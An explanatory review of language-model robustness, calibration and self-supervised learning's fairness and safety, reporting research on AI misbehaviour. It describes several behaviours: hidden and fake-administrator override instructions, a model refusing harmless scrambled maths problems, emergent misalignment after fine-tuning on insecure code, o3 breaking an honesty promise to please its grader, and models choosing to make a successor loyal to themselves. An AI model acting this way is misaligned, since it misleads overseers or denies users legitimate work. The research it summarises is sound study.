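In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school maths questions from GSM8K and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They reported lower scores across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models, all with under 30 billion parameters, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which could account for the change in four of the eight. With only 100 original questions, however, this analysis could miss a real drop of several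 points.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested 18 models on 1,051 difficult problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian students. Renaming the variables, so that a radius *r* became "monument" or a string of random letters, usually lowered the models' scores by a few points at most. Scores fell more when the setting changed but the plan of proof stayed the same, as when a problem about a buoy made of two cones became one about a single cone. On these rewrites, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%.

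Part of this drop reflects harder problems. A separate model, which was not given the test results, rated 487 of the rewrites harder than the originals and only 27 easier. On the 537 pairs it rated equally difficult, average accuracy fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a loss of 3.4 points, or about a sixth of the original score. Accuracy also fell for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 56.6% to 32.9% on 76 problems, though some of those rewrites may have been harder than the originals.

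Average scores also hide some inconsistency. When the new variable names were descriptive, accuracy barely changed, but the models failed about 30% of the problems they had solved in the original wording and solved a similar number they had previously failed. Some of this is ordinary variation between attempts. In formal theorem proving, most of the models in *MathAdv* (2026) failed only the equivalent rewrite of a problem more often than they failed only the original, but the counts were small.

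### Irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant clause to a math problem could cut language models' accuracy by up to 65%. For example, suppose a problem says that a baker sells 40 loaves in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and that 6 of the loaves have seeds. Asked for the total sold, a model might subtract the 6 and answer 64 instead of 70.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced this error inside Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model. The model has discarded the story's details by about layer 22, chosen the operations by layer 36, and filled in the numbers by layer 40. The irrelevant clause disrupts the choice of operations. They then doubled the output of 134 attention heads, the components that move information between words, that had been counteracting the distraction. With this change,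 the model solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong, compared with 19% when they amplified randomly chosen heads. This suggests that the model has a working procedure that irrelevant facts can disrupt, which is a less serious fault than having no procedure.

Stronger models resist such distractions better, at least in English. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 school questions into 4,473 tests, with changes at up to five levels of strength. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled irrelevant material well, while GPT-4o mini fell below 80% of its usual accuracy. But in *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, adding two irrelevant details lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 20%. The larger drop may be due to the language, or the added details may have been more misleading.

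### Rare formats

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote AIME competition problems in 13 ways that a person could undo with pen and paper. For example, they reversed the words, mixed two problems together, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. They explained the rule wherever the model needed it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% and 47% for two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B.

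Formats that split words into single characters were especially hard, probably because models learn from tokens that usually contain several characters. Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer may explain some of the open models' drop in scores, since answers that reached it counted as failures.

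Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training leads it to treat scrambled text as an attack. The leading models of early 2026 could therefore handle scrambled text nearly as well as ordinary text, though they did not always do so.

### Generalisation or overlap with training text

A model can do well on a test because it has learned a method or because the questions were in its training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a way to distinguish the two by changing the questions. If a small edit changes the right answer, a model that reasons should change its answer too, but it should give the same answer to a paraphrase. A model that relies on memory may repeat its old answer after the edit and change its answer after the paraphrase.

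Results from such tests vary. *GeoLaux* (2025) changed the numbers in 159 geometry problems. Accuracy didn't change significantly, and models almost never gave the old answers. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models examples of the new rules, but they often went back to ordinary arithmetic. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the question itself from problems, and models still got 20–40% of them right. Memorization could explain this, and the models' reasoning did match their reasoning on the full problems, but it's often possible to guess a word problem's question from the rest of its text.

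Memory and reasoning also seem to depend on partly different weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit that cut a model's recall of memorised passages to 3–16% of its original level. After the edit, the model's accuracy was 95–106% of its original level on logic problems, 74–86% on questions about facts, and 66–74% on arithmetic-heavy maths.

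Overlap between benchmarks and training text can raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks, while one trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3%. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored higher than both, averaging 61.2%.

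Filters that look for matching strings miss benchmark questions that have been reworded. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's post-training data for such rewordings and fine-tuned models on them. Scores rose even on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Material that was only similar in topic gave no such gain. A higher score on unseen questions can therefore come from familiarity with one benchmark's style.

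Overlap can't explain everything, because the open problems that AI systems have solved had no published solution to copy.

### Calibration

A model's errors on unfamiliar questions do less harm if its confidence helps users tell which answers to doubt. When a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, about 800 are right. If only 600 are right, the model is overconfident.

The next-token loss rewards calibration because confident mistakes are expensive. Take questions with two possible answers, where a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 80% but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

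0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 2.32 = 1.12 bits

Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.97 bits, so training pushes it in that direction.

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident when it gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, a model might answer two-choice questions on which its preferred answer is right 60% of the time. If it gives that answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.52. If it always gives the preferred answer, its average reward is 0.60. Training can therefore push the model's confidence towards 100% while its preferred answer is still right only 60% of the time.

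GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after post-training, according to OpenAI's 2023 report on the model. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. They drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 40 of the 50 meant Paris, the model's confidence was 80%. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family of models, fine-tuning on example answers, which still uses the next-token loss, hurt calibration only a little, but further training on preferences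 made it much worse.

Written reasoning could also worsen calibration, even in base models. On school maths, the models' most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the samples gave that answer, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. On a hard maths problem, it usually can't do this until it has worked through the steps.

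The calibration theory covers questions similar to the training text. It does not guarantee that a base model will remain calibrated on unfamiliar questions, where a warning of possible error would be most useful.

### Confident false answers

Even a perfectly calibrated model gives false answers. One in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence is wrong, and the wording may not show which. When asked for an obscure person's birthday, a base model may spread its probability over hundreds of dates, but it still states one as plainly as it would a well-known date. Most users never see the probabilities that would show this uncertainty.

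Further training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but only if the scoring makes this worthwhile. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" still scores 0, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

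Golsefid also tested questions that have no answer. The four models reliably objected when essential information was missing or when the question cited invented evidence. But all of them did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, and usually calculated an answer anyway. Such a question might ask how many eggs are left after a cook takes 15 from a box of 12. The models included o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained for reasoning, but none of the leading models of late 2026.

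### Hostile prompts

Pretraining alone does not make a language model reliably resistant to hostile prompts. In ordinary writing, an instruction is often followed by a compliant response, so a base model may continue a hostile instruction by complying with it. The next-token loss does not distinguish a user's request from a command an attacker has hidden in a web page, or a harmless request from a dangerous one.

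Post-training can add these distinctions. Developers train models on examples of refusals, teach them whose instructions take priority, and include known attacks in the training data, much as adversarial training does for images. This makes attacks harder, but the training examples can't include every prompt an attacker might invent. Post-training also doesn't reliably remove behaviour that someone planted through the pretraining text.

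Even post-trained models have trouble with conflicting instructions. Golsefid added sentences to maths questions that ranged from a mild suggestion of the wrong method to a fake administrator's command to override the task. Every model fell below 80% of its usual accuracy for at least one strength of added instruction. The test is somewhat harsh, since a model that obeys "ignore the problem" may be doing what its user wants. Training a model to be more suspicious also has a drawback, and Claude's refusals of harmless scrambled problems may be an example.

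## Whether self-supervised models are fairer or safer

A model can be reliable on average and still work worse for some people, or pursue goals its developers didn't intend. When researchers call self-supervised learning beneficial, they may mean any of three things, which need different evidence: that its models treat groups of people more equally, that they are less likely to behave harmfully, or that work on the method makes AI safer overall.

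### Faces, labels and household objects

The best-known claim about fairness comes from Goyal and colleagues, who trained a model on a billion unfiltered Instagram images. In one test, a program matched a photograph of a face to the most similar face in a collection of 24,108 others, then checked whether the two people had the same recorded gender. The table shows how often they did.

| Training | Images | Women | Men | Gap | Women with darker skin |
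|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ImageNet | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24 points | 58.2% |
| Self-supervised | ImageNet | 62.1% | 93.0% | 31 points | 50.3% |
| Self-supervised | Instagram | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9 points | 78.2% |
| Self-supervised, 10 billion parameters | Instagram | 93.9% | 95.8% | 2 points | 90.3% |

All the models except the largest have the same network design. Removing the labels while keeping ImageNet's images widened the gap. Switching to Instagram images cut it from 31 points to 9, and using a larger network cut it to 2. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the Instagram images helped because they show many more people, while ImageNet mostly shows objects. The Instagram set also had hundreds of times as many images, so we can't tell from this test whether variety or quantity narrowed the gap, but the missing labels weren't the main cause.

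Self-supervised models compared more favorably in a second test. The team fine-tuned each model on a subset of a larger version of ImageNet, then recorded which labels it gave to nearly 3,000 faces. The model pretrained with ImageNet labels gave an animal label, such as "swine" or "ape", to between 1.8% and 6.0% of the people in each combination of gender and skin tone. The self-supervised model pretrained on the same images did so for 0.1% to 0.3%. Since 0.1% is about one face per group, the differences among the self-supervised models mean little, but their lead over the supervised model is large. In a similar test of *DINOv2*, harmful labels appeared only twice, both times on pictures with something like prison bars in the background.

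The remaining test used photographs of everyday objects from 289 households in 54 countries. A model got a picture right if the correct object was among its five best guesses. Siméoni and colleagues later repeated the test with newer encoders.

| Model | Poorest homes | Richest homes | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 48.3% | 77.9% | 54.2% | 76.2% |
| Goyal's largest model | 59.7% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
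| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

Accuracy rose most for poor households, and the gap between rich and poor shrank from 30 points to 21. Whether this counts as fairer depends on the measure, because errors fell by a larger proportion for rich households. The supervised model made 2.3 times as many errors on pictures from the poorest homes as on those from the richest, and DINOv3 made 3.3 times as many. Goyal and colleagues did not report results for a self-supervised ImageNet model on this test, so we can't tell from it how much the training objective contributed.

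Goyal and colleagues tested a self-supervised model on recognising hateful memes. It scored 66.8, slightly below the 68.1 of the supervised model with the same design. The Instagram models scored 72.2 and 73.4. Goyal and colleagues also warn developers not to treat any of these tests as approval for a particular use. For example, installing a system at a border could still be a bad idea even if it recognises everybody's gender equally well.

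### Later evidence on the objective

The strongest later support comes from medical and behavioural data. Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, trained the same small network with labels and with a version of SimCLR, on three collections of measurements from people, including hospital records. They reasoned that labels can contain human prejudice, and that an encoder trained before it meets any labels should absorb less of it. One of their measures was

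deviation = |1 − P(Y = 1 | group A) / P(Y = 1 | group B)|

where Y = 1 means that the model gives a positive prediction, such as a warning that a patient is in danger. If it warns about 8% of women and 10% of men, the ratio is 0.8 and the deviation is 0.2, the edge of what the researchers count as fair. They compared more than 100 models, freezing different layers of the encoder during fine-tuning. With some of these choices, self-supervision improved fairness by up to 30% and cost about 2% in performance. This is a cleaner comparison than Goyal's because the data stays fixed, though "up to 30%" describes the best settings rather than a typical result.

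Equal warning rates aren't always desirable either, because a good model should warn more often about a group that really is at greater risk. The team therefore also compared rates of missed cases and false alarms, which affect patients differently.

Other studies found no general protection from bias. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, reject the assumption that bias comes from labels, and show that the number of biases depends on the training method. Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, also measured the direction of each bias. For a picture w of a person, they took its average similarity to pleasant pictures minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones, and called this s(w). The bias between groups X and Y is then

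d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / σ

where σ is the spread of s over both groups. A value of zero means no difference. With people with light skin as X and people with dark skin as Y, the self-supervised model BEiT scored 1.14 and another, MSN, scored −1.09, although both had learned from the same version of ImageNet. One associated light skin with pleasant pictures and the other dark skin. So the objective does affect bias, but not in a direction that anyone could have predicted from the absence of labels.

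All six models in the comparison, whatever their training objective, linked men with careers and women with family, and thin people with pleasant things. On average, larger models had weaker biases, and models that compare altered copies of an image had fewer biases than models that reconstruct it. The comparison measured bias in the models' internal representations, which does not necessarily lead to biased decisions.

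The amount of training can matter as much as the method. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tested a label-free objective on photographs of celebrities, using a linear probe to predict whether annotators had called a person attractive. It reports that between the 49th and the 200th pass through the data, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.8%, while the fairness gap between men and women grew from 3.2% to 31.7%. Selecting the model by accuracy alone would therefore have favored a much less fair version. The task is odd because "attractive" is itself a prejudiced label, but accuracy can also be a poor guide to fairness in medicine. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), good overall performance did not reliably predict fair results for each group of patients.

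### Biases in web data

If the images largely determine how fair a model is, collecting more of them from the web could make it more or less fair. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often. People who looked white appeared with such words 22% less often than predicted.

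The team then tested how much of this passes into models. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in pictures whose captions contained the word with how strongly CLIP models trained on the collection associated the word with women. A linear fit accounted for roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias, and the image generator Stable Diffusion gave similar results. The rest could come from indirect associations or from training itself. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

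More data of the same kind doesn't remove bias. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on 400 million and 2.3 billion captioned images. With the larger dataset, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5%, but the average score for "criminal" on photographs of Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

These models learned from captions, so the results are about weak supervision. An encoder trained only on images is not trained on the word "criminal", but it can still learn that women appear more often in homes and men more often on building sites. A classifier trained on top of it can then associate words with those patterns. Leaving out captions removes one source of prejudice, but the images are another, which is probably why Goyal's results depended so much on where the images came from.

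### The case for a pure predictor

A separate concern from fairness is that a very capable system might deceive people or resist control to reach a goal. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, proposed in 2019 that self-supervised learning might avoid this.

*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019) considers how people might build AGI, a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for what its actions achieve, so it favours systems that plan to change the world. Self-supervised learning only adjusts a model's weights after each prediction so that they would have given the right answer a higher probability. If a model stumbled on the idea of threatening people to make them write more predictable text, the threat would not lower the loss, because the training text is already fixed. Training would therefore not reinforce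 the idea.

Byrnes attached four conditions to this argument:

- The system answers questions and takes no other action.
- People ask only about imaginary situations in which no such AI exists, such as how someone in that world might design a better solar cell. This keeps the system from predicting the effects of its own answers.
- Developers fix the training data in advance and stop all learning before use.
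- Answers come through the original prediction task, with no new output trained for the purpose.

Byrnes soon had doubts, and the follow-up *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* raises a concern about a predictor that models its own interactions with people. A forecast that a bank will fail, for instance, can start the run that makes it fail. A system that took this into account could be accurate by choosing forecasts that come true because people hear them. Byrnes later added notes to the original post saying that its central argument now seemed less certain and the whole direction less exciting.

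Today's systems also fail to meet most of the argument's conditions. Developers connect language models to browsers and computers, let them act for hours, and train them with rewards. Even if the argument is right, it applies to a kind of system that nobody is selling.

Even a predictor that met every condition could produce harmful text, because the text it predicts might have a harmful author. Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this objection in their 2023 work on conditioning predictive models. If a user asks for a brilliant research paper from ten years in the future, an accurate predictor has to account for who would be writing such papers by then. If the likely author is a deceptive AI, the best prediction is the paper that AI would write. The predictor needs no bad intentions of its own to produce such a paper, and a better predictor would imitate the deception more convincingly.

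### Knowing what people value

John Wentworth makes a more ambitious argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020), about how a system might come to act on human values. The argument starts from the observation that networks trained without labels often represent "tree" in a simple way, such as one direction in their internal numbers. The concept is useful because it summarises the information about a huge number of molecules that matters to anything some distance away. Wentworth calls such a concept a natural abstraction.

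A model that predicts people well has to represent their values, and Wentworth gave a 70% chance that this representation would be simple too. Developers would then train the model on feedback about what people like, which is only a rough stand-in for those values. But the model would already represent the values themselves, and using that representation might be the easiest way to score well. Wentworth put the chance that the model would use it at 10–20%, which gives about 10% for the whole path.

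The estimate is low because the feedback has to be good enough to point to human values, but not so good that the model learns to predict the feedback process instead. A model that learned exactly what makes raters approve would score better than one that did what they wanted. Wentworth wasn't sure that any feedback meets both conditions.

Knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A swindler may understand an old man's hopes better than the man's children do. A base model trained on the web has to predict kind letters and blackmail equally well, so its behavior depends on whose words it is continuing.

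### How text about AI changes behaviour

One character that a model has to continue is the AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on stories and articles about AI affects how a model continues this character. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which affected about 9% of documents. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

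The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it two actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

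| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model had almost no preference. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on the textbook questions. Good examples had a large effect even in situations they didn't describe, which suggests the model learned something general about how an AI assistant behaves.

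The difference persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model represents it clearly. Choosing an option in a quiz is also very different from taking an action with consequences.

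This counts against both optimistic arguments in their simple form. The four models had the same training objective, but their choices ranged from almost indifferent to mostly good, so training a model to predict doesn't by itself determine how it will behave. Developers can improve its behavior by adding good examples to the training data. Adding them only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on ability tests fell by at most four points. An attacker could also use training data to change a model's behavior, as the experiments on planted text show.

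Later training can also bring out bad characters that the model learned in pretraining. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning it. The model then gave hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a lesson, so the code alone didn't cause it. One explanation is that the model had already learned a coherent representation of a malicious assistant, and using it was the easiest way to fit the examples. If so, Wentworth was right that prediction produces simple representations of human character, but a small amount of training can select a malicious one.

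### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning adds the problem Wentworth feared, in which a model learns about the scoring process and optimizes for that. This is hard to detect because a model that optimizes for a high score behaves the same as one that pursues its developers' goals whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish models that follow their developers from models that follow the grader. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents that read like ordinary pretraining text. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two. The copy trained on the first set should act more honestly than the other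 if the model follows its developers, and less honestly if it follows the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
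|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely during training to follow the programming style the grader supposedly preferred, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

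The late version of o3 was honest 91% of the time when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. It would have passed an ordinary safety test that rewarded honesty.

Byrnes's contrast between the two kinds of training therefore has some support, since rewards do seem to teach a model to aim at rewards. But even the early version had been through some reinforcement learning, and the study didn't measure the base model, so it doesn't show that a pure predictor would score zero. Predictors also aren't neutral, since next-token training on invented documents was enough to change the models' behavior in the study.

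### When safer also means more capable

Even if self-supervised learning makes models more robust, it also makes them more capable. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that this complicates any claim that self-supervised learning makes AI safer. As an example of the problem, they cite their own 2019 work, in which they and other researchers claimed that self-supervision improves robustness.

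Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a more capable model avoids more mistakes but is also more dangerous if a criminal uses it or people lose control of it. A method that raises a safety score only by making the model better at everything may therefore leave the world no safer. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general ability, by raising safety more than general progress would have done anyway. They recommend testing how a method affects both. They see little need for safety researchers to add to general ability, because companies already spend heavily on it.

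Effective robustness applies the same idea to images by subtracting the robustness that a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. The 2019 rotation task does rather well by this standard, since it helped much more on damaged photographs than on ordinary ones. Large-scale pretraining is harder to judge this way because it is the main source of language models' general ability.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, extended the test to many safety benchmarks in a paper called "Safetywashing". They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one capability score for each model:

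Cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j, rescaled so that all tests have the same average and spread. The weights w are the first principal component, which captures as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case roughly three quarters. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between C and each safety benchmark. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it was about 0.8, so a company could report progress on truthfulness by releasing a larger model. For a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, it was close to −0.9, because more capable models have more of this knowledge. Safety research has more to add where the correlation is weak or negative.

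However, patients benefit when a model reads their scans more reliably, whether the improvement came from a safety project or a bigger network. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves count reliability in "nines", so going from 99% to 99.9% adds one nine and removes nine out of ten failures. A high correlation among existing models also doesn't guarantee that the next model will follow the pattern, so someone still has to test it.

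The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A hospital choosing a model should care about how often it fails, while a foundation deciding which research to fund should ask what would happen without its money. General pretraining will go ahead regardless, so changing the pretraining text is a better candidate for funding. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, this change made a model choose far fewer bad actions while slightly reducing its general ability. This result is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for.
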